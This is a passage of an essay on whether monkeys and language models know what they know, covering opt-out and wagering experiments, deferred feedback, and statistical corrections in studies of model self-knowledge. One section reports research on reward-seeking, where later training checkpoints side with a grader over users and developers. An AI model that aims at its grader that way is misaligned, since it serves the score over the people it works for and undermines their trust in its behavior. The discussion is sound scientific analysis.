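The successful monkey also made a systematic error, which helps show whether he declined displays because similar ones had brought timeouts. Smith and colleagues sorted the displays into 26 bins by density, with "sparse" correct for bins 1 to 13 and "dense" correct for the rest, but the monkey switched from mostly "sparse" to mostly "dense" at bin 9. When he answered, he was therefore right on 95% of the displays in bin 6 but only 24% of those in bin 13. An animal that avoided whatever had brought timeouts should have declined bin 13 far more often than bin 6, but he declined the two equally often. He declined most around bin 9, and less the further a display was from it in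 either direction.

Smith and colleagues conclude that the monkey's opting out tracked his difficulty in deciding rather than the pattern of rewards. The figures support this, but they also pose a problem for a metacognitive interpretation. Hampton's criteria require that an animal skip the questions it would have failed. This monkey failed bin 13 about three times in four, yet he skipped it no more often than a bin he almost always got right. In this range, his indecision was a poor guide to his accuracy.

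The delayed feedback probably helped to keep the two apart by making it hard for him to discover that his boundary was wrong. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the method somewhat artificial. Outside the laboratory, an animal learns the limits of its knowledge partly from errors and punishments.

### New tasks, and an opt-out response that earns nothing

A change in density still leaves the monkey with a familiar task, so Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, combined deferred feedback with a transfer test. Monkeys and humans worked through a series of quite different tasks. A monkey that had learned to judge density, for example, might then judge whether lines were short or long, or whether ellipses were round or flat. It could not solve some of these tasks by the number of lit pixels, so what it had learned about density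 did not help with those. In every new task, feedback came only in summary form after a block.

Both species still declined the most difficult trials. Couchman and colleagues suggest that the monkeys' opting out could reflect a higher-level process of monitoring their decisions, though they add that this need not involve full self-awareness. Using both controls together makes a stronger test than using either alone, because an animal that learns from feedback would have to start learning again in each task, with worse feedback than usual.

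Delaying feedback does not remove a direct reward for opting out. Beran, Smith and colleagues removed that reward in *Rhesus Macaques Monitor Uncertainty during Numerosity Judgments* (2006). Two monkeys saw between one and nine dots and judged whether there were more or fewer than a central number, which never appeared on the screen. The team changed the central number between sessions, from 3 up to 7, and varied the arrangement of the dots. A correct answer earned one pellet, and an error brought a 20-second timeout. Opting out brought only the next trial, chosen at random, with no food, hint or guaranteed easy question.

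The monkeys made most of their errors, and opted out most often, on the numbers closest to the central one. When the central number changed, they opted out most on the numbers closest to the new one. A monkey that had simply learned to avoid displays of four dots would have kept opting out on them even after four became an easy number.

### Old rewards and food per minute

Crystal and Foote admire these designs but think that some reward remained in all of them. One source was the monkeys' years of joystick work, including earlier experiments in which they earned food for moving the cursor down, where the question mark now stood. Crystal and Foote argue that this history could leave a weak, constant tendency to move the joystick down, which is enough for the response-strength model to apply.

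Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009), in *The Curious Incident of the Capuchins*, dismiss this idea, comparing it to expecting a volunteer to press the left-hand key because she turned left into the car park. Their better argument is that capuchins readily used a rewarded "middle" response but ignored an unrewarded opt-out response, even though both required the same joystick movement and the animals alternated between the two tasks. If rewards for a movement carried over from one task to another, the food they earned for "middle" should have made them opt out as well. This is good evidence against a lasting movement habit in capuchins, though macaques with a different training history might still have one.

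The other source of reward is time. An animal that opts out avoids the risk of a 20-second timeout, so it may reach its next pellet sooner. Crystal and Foote simulated the numerosity experiment with different constant tendencies to opt out and found that food per minute was highest at an intermediate value. Getting food sooner could therefore reward a monkey for opting out, even though the response itself earned nothing.

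Smith and colleagues reply that opting out brings food sooner only if the animal already does it on the right trials. To illustrate both points, suppose that a trial takes 3 seconds and an error adds a 20-second timeout. Half the trials are so easy that the monkey is always right, and on the other half it guesses between two answers.

| What the monkey does | Pellets per minute |
|---|---|
| Answers every trial | 5.6 |
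| Declines only the hard trials | 10.0 |
| Declines half of all trials at random | 4.1 |
| Declines every trial | 0 |

Selective opting out nearly doubles the monkey's food, so Crystal and Foote are right that the incentive remains. Opting out at random reduces its food, so the incentive cannot explain how the monkey selects the hard trials. Smith and colleagues infer that the monkey must be monitoring either trial difficulty or its risk of error. But response competition can also produce this selectivity. If the tendencies to respond "more" and "fewer" are both weak near the central number, a constant tendency to opt out will be stronger than both only there, and the extra food could then keep that tendency at a level that increases the monkey's food.

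Crystal and Foote apply the same reasoning to the monkey that judged density. Once he had learned the discrimination, however he learned it, "sparse" and "dense" must both have been weak where he switched between them. A constant tendency to opt out would then win around his own boundary, which is where he did opt out. They concede that the model doesn't put the peak in quite the right place unless it includes an extra allowance for bias. (They describe the data on a scale of 41 levels with the switch near level 16, while the graph that Smith and colleagues print has 26 bins. Both put the switch well below the middle.)

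The monkey's equal treatment of bins 6 and 13 is strong evidence that it wasn't keeping a tally of timeouts for each kind of display. It is hardly any evidence against response competition, which deferring feedback did not address.

### How much a block total gives away

Pooling the results of four trials makes the connection between rewards and particular stimuli harder to detect but does not remove it. Smith and colleagues therefore overstated their case in 2009 when they wrote that their procedure left monkeys with "no way" to connect the two.

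Suppose a correct answer is worth +1 to the monkey, an error −1 and a declined trial 0. Suppose also that the four trials in a block are independent and that the monkey answers three of them with 75% accuracy, so each of those is worth 0.5 on average. If it answers the remaining trial correctly, the block total will average 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. If it answers wrongly, the total will average −1 + 1.5 = 0.5. The difference is 2 points, the same as with immediate feedback.

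The other three trials add noise. Each has a variance of 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, so together they have a variance of 2.25 and a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The monkey can't tell much about any one answer from a single block, but the noise averages out over many blocks. The table applies this to the two bins from the density experiment.

| Response | Average value of the trial | Average total for the block |
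|---|---|---|
| Answer in bin 6 (95% correct) | 0.90 | 2.40 |
| Answer in bin 13 (24% correct) | −0.52 | 0.98 |
| Decline in either bin | 0 | 1.50 |

A very crude learner could credit every response in a block with the block's total and keep an average for each response in each bin. It would still find that answering beats declining in bin 6 and that declining beats answering in bin 13, but it would need more experience. With immediate feedback, about 11 answers in bin 13 would put their average two standard errors below zero. With block totals, the learner would need about 80 blocks in which it answered a bin 13 display and another 80 in which it declined one. That is a lot, but monkeys in this kind of work complete thousands of trials.

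Some blocks reveal even more. If the monkey is 75% accurate on each of the four trials, its answers are either all right or all wrong in 32% of blocks, and the order of the rewards then makes no difference. If declined trials count toward the four, a monkey that declines three also knows exactly what its one answer earned. Experimenters could limit some of this by putting the same mix of easy and hard displays in every block, so that a hard display no longer predicts a poor total, but a correct answer would still raise the total.

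A real monkey also has to remember what it saw and did until the results arrive, which the calculation leaves out. Research on people suggests that how much this harms learning depends on the task. Smith and others found that deferred feedback spoiled people's learning of categories defined by a hard-to-describe combination of two features, but not their learning of a one-feature rule. Le Pelley and others suspected that the number of features was responsible, and found that deferral did similar damage to people's learning of an easily stated two-feature rule. *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning* (2025) reproduced both findings, each with the original team's stimuli. If Le Pelley and others are right, deferral does not selectively disable one kind of learning. Density is a single feature, so monkeys may cope with deferred feedback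 on density because the task is simple rather than because a more sophisticated process has taken over.

### A simulation that learns from deferred feedback

In *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, Le Pelley (2012) had already tested whether simple reinforcement learning could explain the transfer results of Couchman and colleagues. Le Pelley's simulated animal learned by association from rewards and penalties and had no process for monitoring its decisions. It reproduced the key findings and several others that researchers had presented as challenges to associative accounts. Deferred feedback therefore does not rule out associative learning in the way Couchman and colleagues had argued.

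In *Formal models in animal-metacognition research*, Smith, Zakrzewski and Church (2015) object to what people conclude from such simulations. They fitted two models to about 3,000 trials by a macaque named Murph, who judged density with immediate feedback. The associative model's predictions differed from his choices by an average of 1.9 percentage points, and those of a model in which he placed two confidence limits differed by 1.4. When they fitted the second model to the predictions of the first, the two differed by just over 0.1 percentage points. They call it a fallacy to conclude that an animal is associative because it fits the associative model, since a non-associative animal could fit it too.

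This is a fair reply to anyone who takes Le Pelley's simulation as proof that monkeys learn by association. But it does not restore the original argument, which assumed that associative learning could not produce the results. Smith and colleagues now say only that deferred feedback makes it "difficult" to assign credit to particular responses, and the arithmetic above supports that claim.

Their comparison also leaves out how performance develops, because the two models they fitted to Murph describe finished performance, with the strengths or confidence limits already in place. A learning model makes predictions about that development too. If opting out depends on block totals, it should emerge more slowly in blocks of eight than in blocks of four, and the animal should eventually decline displays like those in bin 13. The monkey in the 2006 study hadn't started declining them when Smith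 and colleagues recorded his choices, which is a point against this kind of learning model unless he needed more trials.

According to Subias and colleagues, researchers now broadly agree that low-level associative learning cannot fully explain the primate results. Deferred feedback, transfer tests and memory tasks all contributed to that agreement, which would be hard to defend with deferred feedback alone.

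### Withholding feedback from a language model

An experimenter can withhold all feedback from a language model by leaving grades for its answers out of the prompt, but this rules out very little, because a habit formed under reward can continue after the reward stops. Switching off Natua's timeouts for an afternoon would not have erased what he had learned from them.

The control was somewhat informative with monkeys because it covered the period of learning. Feedback was already deferred when they first saw the difficult displays of a new task. For a language model, the corresponding period is post-training, which has usually finished before the researcher begins testing.

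Post-training also shows in practice that rewards can shape behavior without being tied to single actions. Developers often give a whole response, which may be thousands of tokens long, a single score. Training then makes every token in a well-scored response a little more probable, including those that contributed nothing. This works because, over many responses, helpful choices appear more often in the ones that score well. A monkey could learn from block totals for the same reason, given enough blocks. Scoring many tokens together adds noise, but the delay does not, because the training program keeps an exact record of every response.

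### Feedback inside the prompt

A model can also learn from marks in its prompt while its weights stay fixed, as Claude Sonnet 3.5 did in the job-offer experiment of Barkan and colleagues. Here the experimenter has complete control and can give the same series of questions in several versions:

- with no marks
- with a mark after each answer
- with the marks for every four answers given together, in random order
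- with false marks, assigned by chance

If the model picks out its likely errors equally well in all four versions, it did not learn to do so from the marks. If it does so only when it gets a mark after each answer, it was probably learning which kinds of question it tends to get wrong.

A language model can learn more from shuffled marks than a monkey can, because it can reread its own answers. If the marks show only that three of its four answers were right, and one answer was an obvious guess, the model can infer that the guess was probably wrong. This inference uses some estimate of its own confidence, so better performance with shuffled marks would not necessarily count against monitoring.

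Shuffling also doesn't change the overall success rate. "Two right out of four" gives the same rate as four separate marks, and a model needs only that rate to become more cautious. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more cautious without getting better at choosing its jobs. Researchers should therefore measure how often a model declines separately from how well it chooses what to decline, because shuffled feedback should mainly interfere with the choosing.

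### How graders treat "I don't know"

Most of a model's history of declining lies in post-training, where much depends on how the grader scores an admission of ignorance. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, an error costs c points and declining earns a points. A model that is right with probability p expects p − c(1 − p) points from answering, so answering pays when:

p > (a + c) / (1 + c)

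If errors lose no points and declining earns none, the confidence threshold for answering is zero, so even a wild guess is worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that most tests of language models are scored this way. They proposed stating a threshold t in a test's instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. With t = 0.9, a model would lose 9 points for an error, so it should answer only if it is more than 90% sure.

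OpenAI gave an example when it announced their paper in September 2025. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, its model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. O4-mini scores two points higher on accuracy alone, but if each error subtracts a point, it scores −51 per hundred questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4. The comparison does not establish why the two models differ, but it illustrates how a developer who selects for accuracy would select against declining.

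Developers can instead reward a model for declining, and Park and colleagues' results show that this can make it much better at saying which answers it knows. But the reward is the same however the model identifies the questions it would fail. The training will therefore strengthen anything that predicts errors, whether that is the obscurity of a name in the question or some trace of a failed attempt to recall the answer.

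### Models that aim at the grader

The rewards discussed so far strengthen whatever the system did before they arrived, as in an associative account. A language model may also respond to rewards it only expects. Researchers call a model reward-seeking if it acts to get a high score, whether or not this is what its users or developers want. Such a model might decline a question because it believes a grader would prefer that, even in an experiment with no feedback.

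Some evidence suggests that training pushes models in this direction. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. The later versions sided more with the grader. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), Van der Weij and colleagues offer a mathematical account of why traits spread during such training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward.

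That prediction also complicates the transfer test. The rule "decline when the grader would reward it" applies to medicine, history and programming, so varied post-training could produce opting out that transfers widely and needs no feedback. This is a first-order explanation because the rule is about the grader. It is also incomplete, since it doesn't explain how the model identifies which of its answers the grader would mark wrong.

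Researchers could use contrastive beliefs to measure how much of a model's opting out depends on the grader. They could teach one copy of a model that its grader gives half a point for declining, and another copy that its grader gives nothing, then put the same questions to both. If the second copy declines less often but still declines the questions it is most likely to fail, the belief has changed its threshold for declining but not how it chooses which questions to decline. If the second copy's choices are no longer related to its errors, its selectivity also depended on the expected reward.

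### Training with block totals

To apply the original control to a language model, a researcher has to supply the reward history. This is possible with an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and train further. The experiment could go as follows:

1. Start with a model that has had no post-training and whose original training text is public. Measure how likely it is to write "I don't know" after each question that the experiment will use.
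2. Reward it for correct answers to easy questions, one at a time, with no way to decline. This corresponds to the monkey's brief practice with the sparsest and densest displays.
3. Add the hard questions, together with an invented word that the model may use to decline. A correct answer scores 1, an error −1 and the invented word 0.
4. Put each question in its own prompt, but reward the responses in blocks of four, so that all four receive the same total.
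5. Save copies of the model throughout the training, and test each copy on new questions without reward.

The hard questions should include some that the model answers consistently but wrongly. These would serve the same purpose as bin 13, because the model shows no indecision about them but loses points whenever it answers.

Block totals weaken the connection between responses and rewards but don't remove it, so the experiment needs a group in which there is no connection. The researcher can create one by giving the subject, after each block, the total earned in some other block.

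| Group | Reward for each response | What the model can learn about declining |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Its own score | Which questions to decline |
| Block | The total for its own block | The same, from noisier rewards |
| Mismatched | The total for an unrelated block | Nothing systematic |

If the model declines well in the individual and block groups but not in the mismatched one, it learned to do so from reward, and deferring the reward only slowed the learning. Like the monkey, it should need many more responses in the block group, because the rewards there are noisier. If the earliest saved copies already decline well, and the mismatched group does as well as the others, the ability must have come from somewhere else. The questions that the model consistently gets wrong then help to show what it is following. If it follows its reward history, it should come to decline those questions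 in the individual and block groups, but if it follows its own indecision, it should keep answering them.

An early success in the mismatched group would still have several explanations. The model may have learned from its original training text which questions people tend to decline. Searching the text would show how often people decline them, but nobody could remove every such passage. The mismatched rewards may also have strengthened the model's existing tendencies, as random reinforcement can. Training several copies with different random pairings would show how much this effect varies the results.

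The whole procedure does not rule out response competition, because the invented word would still win whenever no answer has much probability, whatever the reward schedule. Pooling the rewards also doesn't stop the model from learning a general sign of difficulty. If models tend to do badly on questions with long, technical wording, blocks containing those questions will have lower totals on average, and a model in the block group can learn to decline them whether or not it knows the answers.

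## Can confidence be separated from the difficulty of the question?

A subject can tell from long, technical wording that a question is hard, however the experimenter arranges the rewards. A subject that declines such questions will avoid many errors, but a bystander could do the same just by reading the questions. The cleanest way to separate the subject's confidence from visible difficulty is to ask the same question twice, once when the subject knows the answer and once when it does not. Experimenters can also look for questions that seem easier or harder than they are, or measure how hard each question looks and correct for it statistically. Studies of language models have often relied on statistical correction, which is the least reliable of these methods.

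### The same picture, remembered or forgotten

In *Memory Monitoring by Animals and Humans*, Smith, Shields and colleagues (1998) showed monkeys and people a list of items followed by a single item, the probe. The subject could judge whether the probe had been in the list or respond "uncertain". People usually remember the start and end of a list better than the middle. According to Discover's *Monkeys show they know what they know*, the two rhesus monkeys behaved as people do, tending to answer "there" for the first and last pictures and "don't know" for those in between.

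The experimenters reused a small set of pictures, so a monkey could not tell from the test screen which tests were hard. This rules out even general cues, such as a close resemblance between pictures, that an animal could still use in a transfer test. Someone who had watched the list would have known which pictures came in the middle, but a monkey could use that information only if it remembered something about the picture.

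As Smith and colleagues interpret the results, the monkeys declined when a memory was of intermediate strength. They weren't simply declining whenever a memory was weak, since a picture absent from the list should leave the weakest trace, and the correct response to it was "not there". The response-strength model also predicts declining at intermediate strength if the strength of a memory takes the place of the length of a noise, with "there" as one answer and "not there" as the other. The experiment rules out visible difficulty as an explanation, but it doesn't rule out response competition.

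In 1997, Shields, Smith and Washburn tried to remove stimulus cues by making the primary task more abstract. Two monkeys saw pairs of rectangles filled with lit pixels and could judge whether the densities were the same or different, or opt out. The experimenters mixed several overall densities, so no particular density marked a trial as hard. They also kept adjusting the size of the difference based on each monkey's recent performance. The monkeys opted out most around the point where their answers switched from "same" to "different", and their pattern of responses correlated at 0.98 with that of six people.

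Smith and colleagues argue that the more abstract a judgment is, the less sense it makes to call uncertainty about it a reaction to a stimulus. If an animal reported doubt about whether a proof of God's existence was circular, they say, nobody would call that stimulus control. This is a reasonable point about how sophisticated the judgment is, but it doesn't establish privileged access. The experiment excludes cues tied to particular densities, but anyone who measured the rectangles could still tell which trials were hard, and a monkey could have learned to decline whenever the difference in density was small.

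The capuchins' success with "middle" shows that they could recognize the displays that were hard to call sparse or dense. They still did not use the opt-out response, so recognizing a hard display is evidently not enough to make an animal decline it. Smith and colleagues argue that stimulus cues, response competition and the overall rate of reward cannot explain the difference between the two responses. They think that opting out is a second-order response to the failure of the primary judgment, and that this is why the capuchins found it so much harder than "middle".

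They argue that, with the longer timeouts, the capuchins stood to gain more from opting out than from using "middle". Each 90-second timeout took as much time as about 30 correct trials. But a capuchin could discover this advantage only by opting out fairly often on the right trials, whereas "middle" earned food at once. The results therefore show that a visible cue and a good incentive don't automatically produce opting out. They don't show what macaques use when they opt out, which could be the same cue that the capuchins ignored.

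### When appearances mislead

Ferrigno, Kornell and Cantlon (2017) changed how pictures looked without changing how well monkeys remembered them. *A Similar Basis for Judging Confidence in Monkeys and Humans* (Ferrigno, Bueno and Cantlon, 2019) describes the experiment. A monkey saw a line drawing, then had to find it among four. It bet on its accuracy either before or after choosing. The drawings were black on white in half the trials and pale grey on white in the other half. The monkeys bet high more often when the contrast was strong, although contrast had no detectable effect on their accuracy. People make a similar mistake. In a 2008 experiment by Rhodes and Castel, volunteers expected to remember words in large print better than words in small print, but did not.

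This shows that the monkeys' bets did not depend only on how well they remembered the drawing. It does not show that they ignored their memories, since they still bet high more often when they were right, and the effect of contrast was small. In both monkeys and people, a visible feature can be one of several things that determine confidence.

Ferrigno and colleagues also regard the result as strong evidence against associative learning, because the monkeys lost rewards by relying on contrast. That conclusion seems too strong. An animal might learn from many other pictures that striking ones are easier to match, and keep using this cue after an experimenter made it useless.

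Their 2019 analysis suggests how the monkeys could have learned this. The monkeys bet higher on drawings that were more complex or less like the rest, and were also more accurate on them. The team analyzed only the correct trials to show that the bets did not merely follow accuracy. But a correct choice can come from a strong memory or from a guess, which succeeds one time in four. If monkeys remember complex drawings better, fewer of their correct choices on those drawings will be guesses, so a monkey that relied only on its memory would still bet higher on them. The contrast experiment is more convincing because contrast did not affect accuracy.

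Beran and Friedlein (2025) later found almost the opposite result in *Will Monkeys Wager Differently as a Function of Stimulus Fluency*. They tested capuchins and macaques on pictures that were either easy to see and tell apart or small and easily confused. The monkeys remembered the small, easily confused pictures less well, but their wagers did not change. If they had been basing their wagers on either their memory or the visible difficulty, they should have wagered less on those pictures.

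The stakes may explain this. A high wager earned four pellets for a correct choice and a 30-second timeout for an error, and a low wager earned two pellets or a 10-second timeout. Suppose that a trial takes T seconds without the timeout and that the monkey errs with probability q. The high wager then brings more food per minute whenever:

4 / (T + 30q) > 2 / (T + 10q), which simplifies to T > 10q

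Every trial included a 10-second delay and a second to study the picture, so T was always greater than 10q. A monkey that wanted the most food per minute should have wagered high on every trial, and most of the monkeys settled on one wager. The experiment therefore gave them little reason to reveal what they knew.

In *Studies of Primate Metacognition are Relevant to Determining What Form Introspection Could Take*, Englund and Beran discuss a monkey that declined trials in density bins 6 and 13 equally often. They treat this as another case of metacognitive illusion, but response competition would also explain his choices.

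Zakrzewski and others (2014) changed the stakes while keeping the displays the same. Monkeys banked a token for each correct judgment of a display's density and lost all their banked tokens if they made an error. Instead of answering, they could cash in their tokens. When they had more tokens banked, they cashed in on a wider range of difficult displays, so they were not giving a fixed response to each display. But an observer who could see both the display and the bank would have had the same information. The experiment therefore shows that monkeys adjust how cautious they are, but not that they use private knowledge.

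### A game with a teammate

Researchers can't easily make a language model forget a fact between trials, so *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) measured how hard each question looked and corrected for it. The study tested seventeen models from six companies, including Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. The newest came out in August 2025, so the results may not describe current models.

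Each model first answered every question on its own. In the Delegate Game, it was given questions again and could either answer them or hand them to a teammate, with the aim of maximizing the team's number of correct answers. The prompt began with a record of how often the teammate had been right on 50 other questions. A model that could tell which questions it could answer would keep those and hand over the rest, and it would delegate more readily to a good teammate than to a poor one.

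Ackerman let models delegate questions to a teammate, to discourage them from imitating what people would be expected to know. In a simpler version, a model gained a point for a correct answer, lost one for an error and scored nothing for passing. Models' decisions to pass followed their estimates of how hard a question was for people more closely than their decisions to delegate did.

Two of the four question sets were GPQA, with 447 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, and a selection of 500 questions from SimpleQA. The other two contained the same questions in the opposite format, so that the science questions needed written answers and the factual ones had options. The models' average accuracy was between 30% and 75% on multiple choice and between 9% and 42% on short answers. Ackerman corrected for:

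- the field and human-rated difficulty of each science question
- the topic of each factual question and the type of answer it needed, such as a number
- the length of the question and its share of characters other than letters
- for models that reveal token probabilities, the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would get the question right

The main measure was the partial correlation between a model's decision to answer a question in the game and whether it had got that question right earlier. A partial correlation is what remains after removing what the control variables can predict. Many models had values significantly above zero, but none exceeded 0.3 on any question set, and few succeeded on all four sets. Newer models generally did better.

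Whether an answer was right is a rough guide to how confident the model was, since a model can guess luckily or be confidently wrong. When Ackerman used the probability of a model's preferred answer to separate right answers from wrong ones, the AUC was only between 0.5 and 0.75. A more sensitive measure was the entropy of the model's earlier answer, which describes how evenly it spread its probability over the options:

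entropy = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Entropy is summed over the answer options, so with four options it is 2 bits if all are equally probable and 0 if one has all the probability. After the same corrections, the partial correlation between low entropy and the decision to answer reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. Ackerman could calculate this correlation only on multiple-choice questions and with models whose token probabilities were available.

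The entropy result is better evidence that the models used something besides the measured cues. But response competition predicts it too, since high entropy means that no single answer has a high probability. Ackerman therefore tested some of the more successful models in a version where they wrote only their decision and answered in a later step. The correlation with entropy became smaller but generally remained. Response competition could still explain this, because an answer can influence the decision before the model writes it, as in the earlier illustration.

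The cues that Ackerman tried to remove often predicted delegation at least as well as correctness or entropy did. Nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegation were associated with higher accuracy, so the models were delegating kinds of questions they were relatively good at. Several models delegated more when the answer was a number, although they did better than average on those questions. This resembles the monkeys' bets on high-contrast drawings, except that contrast was merely uninformative for the monkeys, while these cues were misleading.

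Other factors also kept the correlations low. Some models hardly ever delegated, even when the teammate's record was perfect, and the OpenAI models were especially reluctant. When models answered in the game, nearly 30% of their answers differed from their earlier ones, so their earlier confidence was an imperfect measure of their confidence during the game. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes explained its choices by citing its own score on the 50 earlier questions, which it gave as 22%, 36% or 64% in different replies. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose well enough for the team to beat both the model and the teammate working alone, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA.

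Difficulty is less of a confound in Ackerman's other test, the Second Chance Game. Ackerman showed a model a question it had already answered, without showing its answer, then told it that the answer was wrong, whether or not it was, and asked for a different one. To succeed, the model had to work out which option it would have chosen and avoid it, and how hard a question seems does not reveal which option that was. Because any change of wording can alter an answer, Ackerman compared the results with a neutral version, in which the model was told that its earlier response had been lost in transmission.

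Many models changed their answers more often than in the neutral version, though at best about half as much as they should have. Some could have done this by choosing an implausible option or answering more erratically. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the only models whose results Ackerman could not explain in these ways on both multiple-choice sets. Even for these three, a different model might have guessed the original answer, because models often favor the same options. The game also tests whether a model can anticipate its answer, a different skill from judging whether that answer is right.

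### What a statistical correction leaves behind

With one control variable, the formula for a partial correlation is:

r(xy, controlling for z) = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²) × (1 − r_yz²))

Let x be whether the model is right, y whether it chooses to answer instead of opting out, and z how easy the question looks. Each r is an ordinary correlation between two of these variables. The numerator subtracts the part of the correlation between x and y that z accounts for, and the denominator rescales the result.

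Suppose a model chooses which questions to answer entirely by how easy they look. Apparent ease correlates at 0.6 with being right and at 0.6 with choosing to answer. Because it explains the whole connection between them, being right and choosing to answer correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If the researcher measures apparent ease perfectly, the numerator of the partial correlation is 0.36 − 0.36, so the partial correlation is zero, as it should be.

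But a researcher has only substitutes for apparent ease, such as the length of the question or its topic. Suppose that the substitute correlates at 0.8 with the true cue and that its errors are random. Its correlation with each of the other two variables is then 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the partial correlation is:

(0.36 − 0.48²) / (1 − 0.48²) = 0.17

In this example, the model has no access to its own knowledge, but the corrected figure suggests it has some. The table shows how this false result grows as the measurement gets worse.

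| Correlation between the measured cue and the true cue | False partial correlation |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 0 (no correction at all) | 0.36 |

Testing more questions would only make the false result look more certain. With 500 questions, a partial correlation of 0.17 already has a p-value below 0.001.

Nobody knows how well Ackerman's control variables captured what the models were reacting to. Topic and length miss much of what makes a question look hard, such as an obscure name, though a model's estimate of how many people would know the answer may capture some of it. Correlations of up to 0.3 with correctness could therefore come largely from cues that the controls missed. The highest correlation with entropy, 0.5, is harder to explain this way. If the controls correlated at 0.8 with a single cue, that cue would need an unusually strong correlation,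 about 0.86, with both entropy and the decision to answer to produce a 0.5 by itself.

The correction can also remove too much. A model might judge how many people know a fact partly by how easily it can recall the answer itself, as people do when they assume that what is obvious to them is obvious to everyone. Controlling for the model's estimate would then remove some of the self-knowledge the researcher wanted to measure. Because the correction can remove too little or too much, the corrected figures can't be treated as either an upper or a lower limit on self-knowledge.

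### Correcting for skill instead

Psychologists use another statistic, meta-d′, to measure how well confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, correcting for how good the subject is at the primary task. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring the metacognition of AI*, argue that researchers should adopt it for language models, because a model has less information for rating its confidence when it is worse at the task. A model that is guessing can't tell which of its guesses were lucky. If a stronger model's confidence ratings are more informative, that may only be because it is better at the task.

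In this method, d′ measures how well the subject tells apart the two kinds of item in the primary task, such as positive and negative sentences. (Park and colleagues applied the same formula to a model's claims to know an answer.) An ideal observer would use all the information behind its answers when rating its confidence. Meta-d′ is the d′ that such an observer would need to produce the subject's ratings. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′. A value of 1 means that the subject uses all the available information when rating its confidence, and a lower value means that it uses only part of it.

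Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three tasks, which were to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted from it. The models rated their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale. Their ratings were substantially informative in every case, but every M-ratio was reliably below 1.

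The third task shows why the correction matters. GPT-5's d′ was more than twice that of either other model, which would be expected to make its confidence ratings more informative too. The differences in M-ratio were too uncertain to establish that GPT-5 used its information more efficiently. On sentiment, where the three models performed about equally well, DeepSeek's M-ratio was 0.16 below GPT-5's and 0.20 below Mistral's.

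Meta-d′ is useful for such comparisons, but it does not remove the influence of stimulus cues. In a two-choice task where half the questions look easy and half look hard, a model might get 90% of the easy-looking questions right and 60% of the hard-looking ones. It could report high confidence whenever a question looks easy and low confidence otherwise, without using any information about its own answer.

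The model's overall accuracy is 75%, which corresponds to a d′ of 1.35 if it has no bias toward either answer. It gives high confidence to 60% of its correct answers and 20% of its errors. An ideal observer would need a d′ of about 1.72 to match those ratings on questions of uniform difficulty, so the model's M-ratio is 1.72 / 1.35, or about 1.3. The model exceeds the supposed optimum of 1 even though it only reads the label on the question, because the calculation assumes a single level of difficulty and the model's ratings benefit from the difference between two levels.

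The same caution applies to animals. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance* reports ratios of meta-d′ to d′ for four macaques on a memory task and a perceptual task. The monkeys showed their confidence by how long they would wait for a reward, a method called time wagering. All the ratios were significantly above zero, so the waiting times carried information about the monkeys' accuracy, but that information could have come from a visible sign of difficulty.

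### Comparing the model with an outsider

A researcher who cannot list every cue can train a separate system to find the useful ones and predict the model's errors. If the model still predicts its own errors better, it may have information that the separate system lacks. Binder and others (2024) used this approach. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reports that a model in that study predicted its own behavior better than another model with equal information about that behavior. It could do so only after being fine-tuned for the task. Binder and others also acknowledged that the model might simply be running its usual answering process and reporting the result.

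In 2025, Song and others proposed a stricter standard, under which a model's reports about itself must be more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation matters because an outsider with unlimited computing could run an exact copy of the model, leaving nothing about it private. The reports must beat every process within that limit because a researcher could otherwise make any model look introspective by comparing it with a poor predictor. Song and others found that some apparent successes do not meet this standard.

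To apply the comparison to opting out, suppose a model would get 60% of 1,000 questions right and opts out of 300, of which it would have failed 210. Its accuracy on the other 700 is then about 73%. An outside predictor, trained on the model's results with other questions, also selects 300 questions, including 195 the model would have failed. If the model skipped those 300 instead, its accuracy on the rest would be about 71%. Opting out therefore raised accuracy by about 13 points, but public information could have produced about 11 of them.

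If the outsider does as well as the model, this shows that the model's choices need no private information. A better score for the model is harder to interpret, because the outsider may have missed a public cue that the model noticed. The outsider should therefore be at least as capable as the model and should see many of the model's past successes and failures. Kadavath and colleagues came fairly close to this when they compared two models, and they found that the advantage of self-prediction was small and inconsistent.

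Singh and colleagues use a much simpler outside predictor, a classifier that receives only the model's input. They reexamined work by Ji-An and others, who had reported that language models can predict their own internal activity. In that work, the prompt contained labeled sentences about everyday actions, some of them unethical. The labels came from the model's internal activity when it processed the sentences, and the model had to label new sentences correctly.

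Singh and colleagues tested whether predicting the labels required access to internal activity by training classifiers on the models' embeddings, the numbers a model looks up for each token before it starts to process the text. Embeddings contain none of the later activity from which the labels came. With the same number of examples, the classifiers matched or beat the models' own predictions for the labels based on the main patterns of variation in that activity.

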